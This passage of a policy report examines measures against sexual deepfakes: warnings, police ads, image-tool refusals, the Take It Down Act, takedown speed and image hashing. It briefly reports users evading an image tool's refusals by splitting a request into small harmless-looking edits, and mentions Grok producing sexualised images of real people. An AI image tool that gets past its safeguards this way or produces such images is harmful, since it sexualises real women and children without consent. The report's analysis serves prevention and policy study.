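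These trials show that people who see less abuse do not become less abusive themselves. They do not show whether hiding abuse deters the people who write it, because the researchers randomised readers, not writers. Someone who wrote an offensive post lost only the filtered part of his audience and was not told. An earlier study of Facebook comments, which Grüning and Katsaros cite, is more relevant to writers. When Facebook removed a comment and told its author, he was less likely to post something similar later, but when it hid the comment without telling anyone, his behaviour did not change.

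### Police advertisements

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements aimed at young men in Britain who searched for services that carry out denial-of-service attacks. The advertisements told them that the attacks were illegal. A Cambridge team led by Ben Collier found in *Booting the Booters* (2019) that attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American ones kept rising.

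The same team found that arrests reduced attacks for only about two weeks and that publicised court cases had no consistent effect. Advertisements may do better because they reach people who are still looking for a seller, whereas those people may never hear about someone else's sentence. But the comparison rests on one campaign and two countries, and something else could have slowed attacks in Britain. The researchers also located the targets rather than the attackers, so the comparison is fair only if people mostly attack others in their own country.

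### Searches for deepfakes and requests to image tools

Someone who wants a sexual deepfake usually has to type what he is looking for, so a search engine or an image tool can warn him at that point. There seems to be no published trial of such a warning. Scanlan and colleagues report that Pornhub shows deterrent messages to people whose searches suggest an interest in intimate images shared without consent, but their evaluation covered only searches for child abuse material.

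Google has relied more on demotion, or moving material down the results. In July 2024 it announced that its changes that year had cut exposure to explicit images by more than 70% in searches for fakes of named people, but it did not provide the data outsiders would need to check this. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures what people saw, not what they made. Fewer viewers is better for the woman in the picture, but it would not stop a pupil from finding a nudify app. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found such apps in Google's first 20 results a year later.

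A refusal by an image tool appears at the same moment as a warning would, but it also blocks the act, at least on that tool. The wording may still matter. Mink and colleagues found that a refusal made some people curious, and Fontana and colleagues saw users on X break a request into small edits that each looked harmless. A refusal that looks like a technical fault encourages another attempt, while one that states that the request would sexualise a real person, and that this may be a crime, at least removes the excuse of not knowing.

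An operator could test this by randomising the wording of each refusal and counting how many users rephrase the request within an hour or try again within a month. If 40% of users rephrase after a plain refusal, about 2,300 users in each group would be enough to detect a fall to 36%. A large platform could probably find that many in a day, judging by CIR's count of requests to Grok.

### People who click past a warning

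A warning that stops many casual offenders may still prevent only a small share of the abuse. Fontana and colleagues traced 1,526 sexual images on X to 839 users, of whom 669 had made one each. If a warning had stopped a third of those 669, about the proportion in the picture-sharing experiment, and none of the repeat users, it would have stopped 27% of the offenders but only 15% of the images. If the repeat users mostly targeted the same few women, the share of victims spared would be closer to 27%.

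Warnings also reach people they aren't meant for. Twitter asked outside reviewers to judge replies that its software had flagged, and they found 5% inoffensive. Some people who rang the helpline after seeing a warning on Pornhub were terrified that the police were coming, and others only wanted to know how to get rid of the message. People are more likely to click through warnings without reading them the more often a site warns them when they have done nothing wrong.

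Scanlan et al. and Katsaros et al. both suggest that changing a warning's wording from time to time might slow the loss of attention. None of these trials measured whether fewer people became victims.

A platform's warnings can also provide evidence against people who ignore them. Someone who reads that an act is a crime and continues can no longer plausibly claim that he didn't know, and clicking past the warning leaves a record that a moderator or prosecutor could use.

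## Takedown rules, image matching and protected photographs

After someone clicks past a warning and makes a fake, others can still reduce what he gains from it by removing the picture and blocking copies. They can also act before he starts by making the photograph he needs harder to get or edit.

### What an audience is worth

Removal matters most when the offender made the picture for others to see. Maras and Logie (2024), in a review of measures against sexual deepfakes, list recognition from peers and sexual gratification among the reasons offenders give. Offenders seeking gratification may not need viewers, as those seeking recognition do. Indicator reports that Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher who has herself been a target, wrote that the deeper purpose of such pictures is to humiliate women. Humiliation also requires viewers, or at least a victim who believes people are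 looking.

In the inequality, the offender's gain can be written as

G = b + an

where b is what the picture is worth to him in private, n is the number of people he expects to see it and a is what each viewer adds. In the invented towns, the threshold for using the app was 5. Suppose a boy has a b of 1 and an a of 0.1, and expects 100 viewers. His gain is 11, so he goes ahead. If he expects quick removal to leave him 30 viewers, his gain is 4 and he doesn't bother. A man who wants the picture only for himself, with a b of 8 and an a of 0, makes it either way.

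The boy stops only if he expects the picture to be removed. If he has never heard of a takedown rule, he will post it anyway, and removal limits the harm but does not prevent the offence. How much harm removal prevents depends on how quickly people view the picture. In the next table, which is also invented, a woman finds a fake one day after someone posts it and reports it at once. Views decline at a steady rate.

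| Where the picture is | Half of all views come within | Views before removal, if the platform takes 48 hours | Views before removal, if it takes 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A busy feed or group chat | 12 hours | 98% | 82% |
| A forum thread | 1 week | 26% | 12% |
| A page that appears in searches for her name | 1 year | Under 1% | Under 1% |

A 48-hour limit would therefore do little to stop classmates from seeing the pictures, but it would do a great deal to keep an employer from finding them two years later. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford who studies nudify apps, writes in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* that victims fear anyone who searches for them will find the pictures.

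### What the Take It Down Act requires

The United States adopted a 48-hour takedown limit in the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. The criminal part, which covers both publishing intimate images and threatening to publish them, took effect immediately. It does not punish someone who makes a fake and keeps it private, whereas South Korea's law can.

The other part took effect on 19 May 2026 and applies to "covered platforms", which Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) describes as websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for users' posts. They must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove duplicates. The penalty is $53,088 per violation. Internet providers, email services and sites where user posts are incidental are exempt.

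A valid request has to come from the person in the picture or someone she has authorised. A friend who sees a fake in a group chat can tell her or use the platform's ordinary reporting button, but can't trigger the 48-hour deadline without her authorisation. Indicator points out that many fakes circulate in private groups through disappearing messages, so she may have no way to see the picture herself. The Act's definition of an intimate image also excludes bikini and lingerie pictures, so many of the pictures Grok made would not have qualified.

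### How quickly platforms removed pictures

The best evidence on removal speed predates the Act. In 2024 Qiwei Li and colleagues posted on X 50 AI-made nudes of people who did not exist, then reported them while posing as those people. They reported 25 through X's form for non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringements. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that within 25 hours X had removed all the pictures reported as copyright infringements, but in three weeks it removed none of those reported as nudity.

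A sample of 25 is small. Even if X removed 11% of such pictures, there would be about a one in 20 chance that it removed none of the 25. But the gap between removing none and removing all is far too wide to be chance.

Li concludes that X responds to legal pressure and not to its own policies, and that the Act might therefore work. However, while copyright owners can bring a ruinous lawsuit against a platform that ignores their notices, the Act gives victims no right to sue a platform that ignores their requests. They can only complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. Copyright is also a poor remedy for most victims, because the photographer usually owns the rights to a photograph.

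Nobody seems to have published a comparable test since the duty began. Indicator's newer check, in May 2026, covered reporting forms but not what happened to the reports. By the deadline, Indicator had found a way to report sexual deepfakes on 15 of 16 platforms, all except Apple's app store. It found no form for people without an account on five of the 16, although two of those promised one from 19 May. Such a form matters to a woman whose picture is on a site she has never joined. A student's review that Indicator cites found that advertisements for paid removal services can push the free forms down the search results.

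### Enforcement since May 2026

Shortly before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X, to remind them of the duty. On 19 May the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that miss the deadline or have no removal process. It advised companies to give each request a tracking number so that victims can follow it.

The FTC also warned 12 companies that offer nudify tools because they seemed to have no process for removing images from their platforms. The law is an awkward fit for these tools, because a site that makes a fake nude and returns it to one customer may be showing nothing to the public, and a site that adds a removal form can go on making fakes.

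In September the agency was still asking victims to come forward, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and in October it announced a session for librarians, *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026). By early December it seemed not to have sued any platform over the removal duty or published the number of complaints. Six months is a short time for a federal investigation, but until the first case, platforms have little evidence for estimating their chance of being caught. If each ignored request counted as one violation, ignoring 25 would cost a platform about $1.3 million, which could close a small site but would barely affect a large one.

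Prosecutors have moved faster under the criminal part of the Act. James Strahler, a 38-year-old from Ohio, was the first person convicted under it, and on 8 September 2026 he received 15 years in prison. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that he had pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, as well as to publishing fakes. The sentence covers all three offences, so it is a poor guide to the penalty for publishing fakes alone.

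His case offers little support for deterrence. Local police charged him with misdemeanours in January 2025 and released him, but he went on harassing women until the FBI took over that summer. Removing one tool would hardly have stopped him either, because he had installed more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone, according to *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026) by NCOSE, an American campaign group that lobbied for the law. He also sent threats and pictures straight to his victims' phones, where a removal duty for public platforms does not help.

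Sites that specialise in abuse may not respond. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro followed three sites after the House vote and found no evidence of removals, though their study ended before the takedown duty began.

### False reports and lawful speech

Critics expect platforms to remove too much under the Act. It sets no penalty for bad-faith requests, does not require an appeal process for people whose posts are removed, and protects platforms from liability when they remove lawful content by mistake.

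Suppose a platform thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a takedown request is genuine, and a 1 in 100 chance that the FTC would penalise it for refusing a genuine one. With a penalty of $53,088, the expected cost of refusing is $53,088 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about $5.31. A single post is probably worth less than that to the platform, and a careful check would also cost money, so removal is cheaper even if 99 in 100 such requests are false.

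Pfefferkorn worries most about the removal of consensual material posted by sex workers, posts by queer and trans people, and political speech. President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the law himself. Pfefferkorn also expects uneven enforcement, in which platforms close to the administration, particularly X, face few consequences. If she is right, the law could lead some platforms to remove lawful posts out of caution while a favoured one ignores victims.

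The 2024 audit partly supports her. X removed 25 pictures at the request of people who did not exist, which suggests that it did not check carefully who was asking. Supporters of the Act can answer that platforms have handled copyright notices under a similar system for more than two decades, and that wrongly removing a picture does less damage than leaving a fake nude up. The second argument is persuasive for a single picture, but less so if someone uses false requests to drive a person off a platform.

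Platforms could provide the evidence themselves. Pfefferkorn wants them to publish how many requests they receive and reject, how long removal takes and how many posts they later restore. The Act requires none of this. *The Take It Down Act Is US Law*, a May 2026 commentary on Tech Policy Press, warns that vague duties let companies do the minimum.

### How image matching works

A woman who gets a picture removed from one site may find it on another the next day. Image matching is meant to spare her from reporting every copy. It relies on a hash, a short string of characters that software computes from a file and that identifies the picture without showing it.

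StopNCII, a British-run service for adults, lets a woman select a picture on her own phone or computer, which computes the hash, so the picture never leaves her device. The service adds the hash to a list that it shares with participating companies. Each company compares the list with hashes of what its users upload, and can block or remove matching pictures under its own rules.

The American child protection organisation NCMEC runs a similar service, *Take It Down*, for sexual pictures taken before a person turned 18. It is separate from the Act of the same name. The British IWF keeps a list of hashes of child abuse images, which IWF's *All-time hash data* puts at about 3.2 million. IWF staff can identify these images by looking at them, because a sexual image of a child is illegal whatever the circumstances. They can't tell from an image of an adult whether she consented, so a list for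 adults depends on victims adding to it.

UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* announced at the end of 2025 that the service had reached its two-millionth image. The figure counts images that people wanted blocked and doesn't measure how many uploads platforms blocked.

Image matching began as a response to leaked real pictures, and it works better for them than for fakes. A woman who sent her partner a nude often still has it, so she can submit its hash before he posts anything. She has no copy of a fake until she finds it or someone sends it to her. The main exception is extortion, because a man who threatens her with a fake usually has to show it to her first.

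### Why new pictures escape

With a cryptographic hash, the simplest kind, changing a single pixel in a picture produces a completely different string. *Linking Multi-Site Sex Ad Data at the Individual Level* (2025) contrasts this with perceptual hashing, which tests whether two pictures are essentially the same. The FTC describes the Act's duty as covering "known identical copies", which is closer to what cryptographic hashing detects.

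A simplified perceptual hash shrinks a picture to 64 squares and records a 1 for each square lighter than average and a 0 for each darker one. Two copies of the same picture saved at different quality might differ in 2 of the 64 squares, while two unrelated pictures differ in about 32. The platform has to choose the number of differing squares below which it treats two pictures as the same.

A higher limit catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures. If the squares of unrelated pictures were as random as coin tosses, and the list held 2 million hashes, a limit of 6 squares would wrongly flag about 1 upload in 110,000, and a limit of 10 would flag 1 in 50. Real systems face the same trade-off, though they use longer hashes, which make false matches much rarer.

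Image matching works less well against newly generated fakes, because they aren't copies of an existing picture. If a boy puts the same photograph of a girl through an app ten times, he gets ten different pictures, and the hash of the first is little use against the other nine. Pfefferkorn expects victims to struggle to keep up for this reason. AI therefore weakens a defence that worked fairly well against leaked photographs, a harm that is easy to miss when comparing AI with photo editors.

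A platform could search for the woman's face instead of a particular picture, but it would have to scan everyone else's face too. Software also can't reliably determine whether a fake shows a real person. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research in which people's judgements of identity differed from computer measures of similarity, and treats the question as unsolved for AI images. It also raises the possibility that a court could one day treat a model variant as equivalent to an image, since legal guidance already does this for data that someone can convert into one. Researchers would first have to establish whether people can reliably recover images from such models. If they can, the law might cover variants trained on one woman's face as well as the pictures they generate.

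Matching images of adults is largely voluntary for companies in the United States, although the FTC's letters urged companies to share hashes with StopNCII and NCMEC, as The Record reports. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, has gone further. Its first codes under the Online Safety Act, in December 2024, recommended that many services match uploads against known child abuse images, and in June 2025 it proposed extending this to intimate images of adults. A service can depart from the codes if it meets its legal duties in another way.

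Demand for removal is growing in Britain. Children reported 420 sexual images of themselves that they believed to be fake in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). The reports went to Report Remove, a service run by the IWF and the helpline Childline. Some of the fakes may not involve AI, and the increase may be because more children have heard of the service.

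### Protecting the photograph

Some researchers have tried to protect photographs directly by adding faint changes, invisible to people, that are meant to make AI software edit the picture badly. These protections have a weak record so far. They often fail on models other than the ones their designers tested, and someone who posted a protected photograph three years ago can't update the copies that people have saved. No trial seems to have measured whether people who use such protection have fewer fakes made of them.

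Even perfect protection for one photograph does little if others of the same girl are unprotected. A steering lock worked because a thief who wanted that car had to get past it, but a pupil who targets a particular girl can use any photograph of her. If she protects 39 of the 40 that are online, the pupil can use the last one.

Advice to post fewer pictures has the same weakness, though it used to be more useful. Maras and Logie explain that some early face-swapping programs needed a large amount of material to produce a convincing fake. A private person with few pictures online was therefore fairly safe. Now that a single photograph is enough, everyone with a school portrait is a suitable target, even if they haven't changed how they live.

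### Who does the work

Women's groups and many researchers object that such advice makes women and children responsible for preventing other people's offences. It is also impractical for anyone whose work is public. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites a 2024 count that found tens of thousands of sexual deepfakes of 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women. It also describes victims withdrawing from online life for fear of more harassment. Withdrawal is part of the reward for offenders who want to silence a woman, like the harassers Maras and Logie describe, who targeted an investigative journalist in India with fake pornography after she spoke up about the rape of a child.

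Defenders of the advice reply that recommending a precaution does not blame the victim, just as people lock their doors without accepting blame for burglary. They add that a girl can make her account private tonight, whereas a law takes years. This is a fair reply when the offender is a stranger, because a private account hides her photographs and her list of friends, and an extortionist needs both to make a fake and threaten to send it to her friends. It is a poor reply when the offender is a classmate, and the surveys of cyberstalking found little sign that victims' own precautions protect them.

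Institutions can do target hardening on behalf of the people at risk. A school can stop publishing named portraits of pupils, and a platform can block AI editing of other people's photographs unless those people have agreed to it.

Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025), in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, interviewed 13 people who had reported intimate images to platforms. They found the reporting processes hostile, opaque and ineffective, with forms too narrow to describe what had happened. Thirteen interviews can't show how common this is, but the 2024 audit found much the same about X. The Act sets a deadline for the platform, but the victim, as Li told Hindi, must still search for the pictures, document them, report them, check whether they were removed and start again when they reappear.

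If ten different fake images of a victim each appear on four platforms and each report takes 15 minutes, she needs ten hours to report what a boy with an app made in a few minutes. If the platforms shared hashes automatically, she would need only one report per image, or two and a half hours in total.
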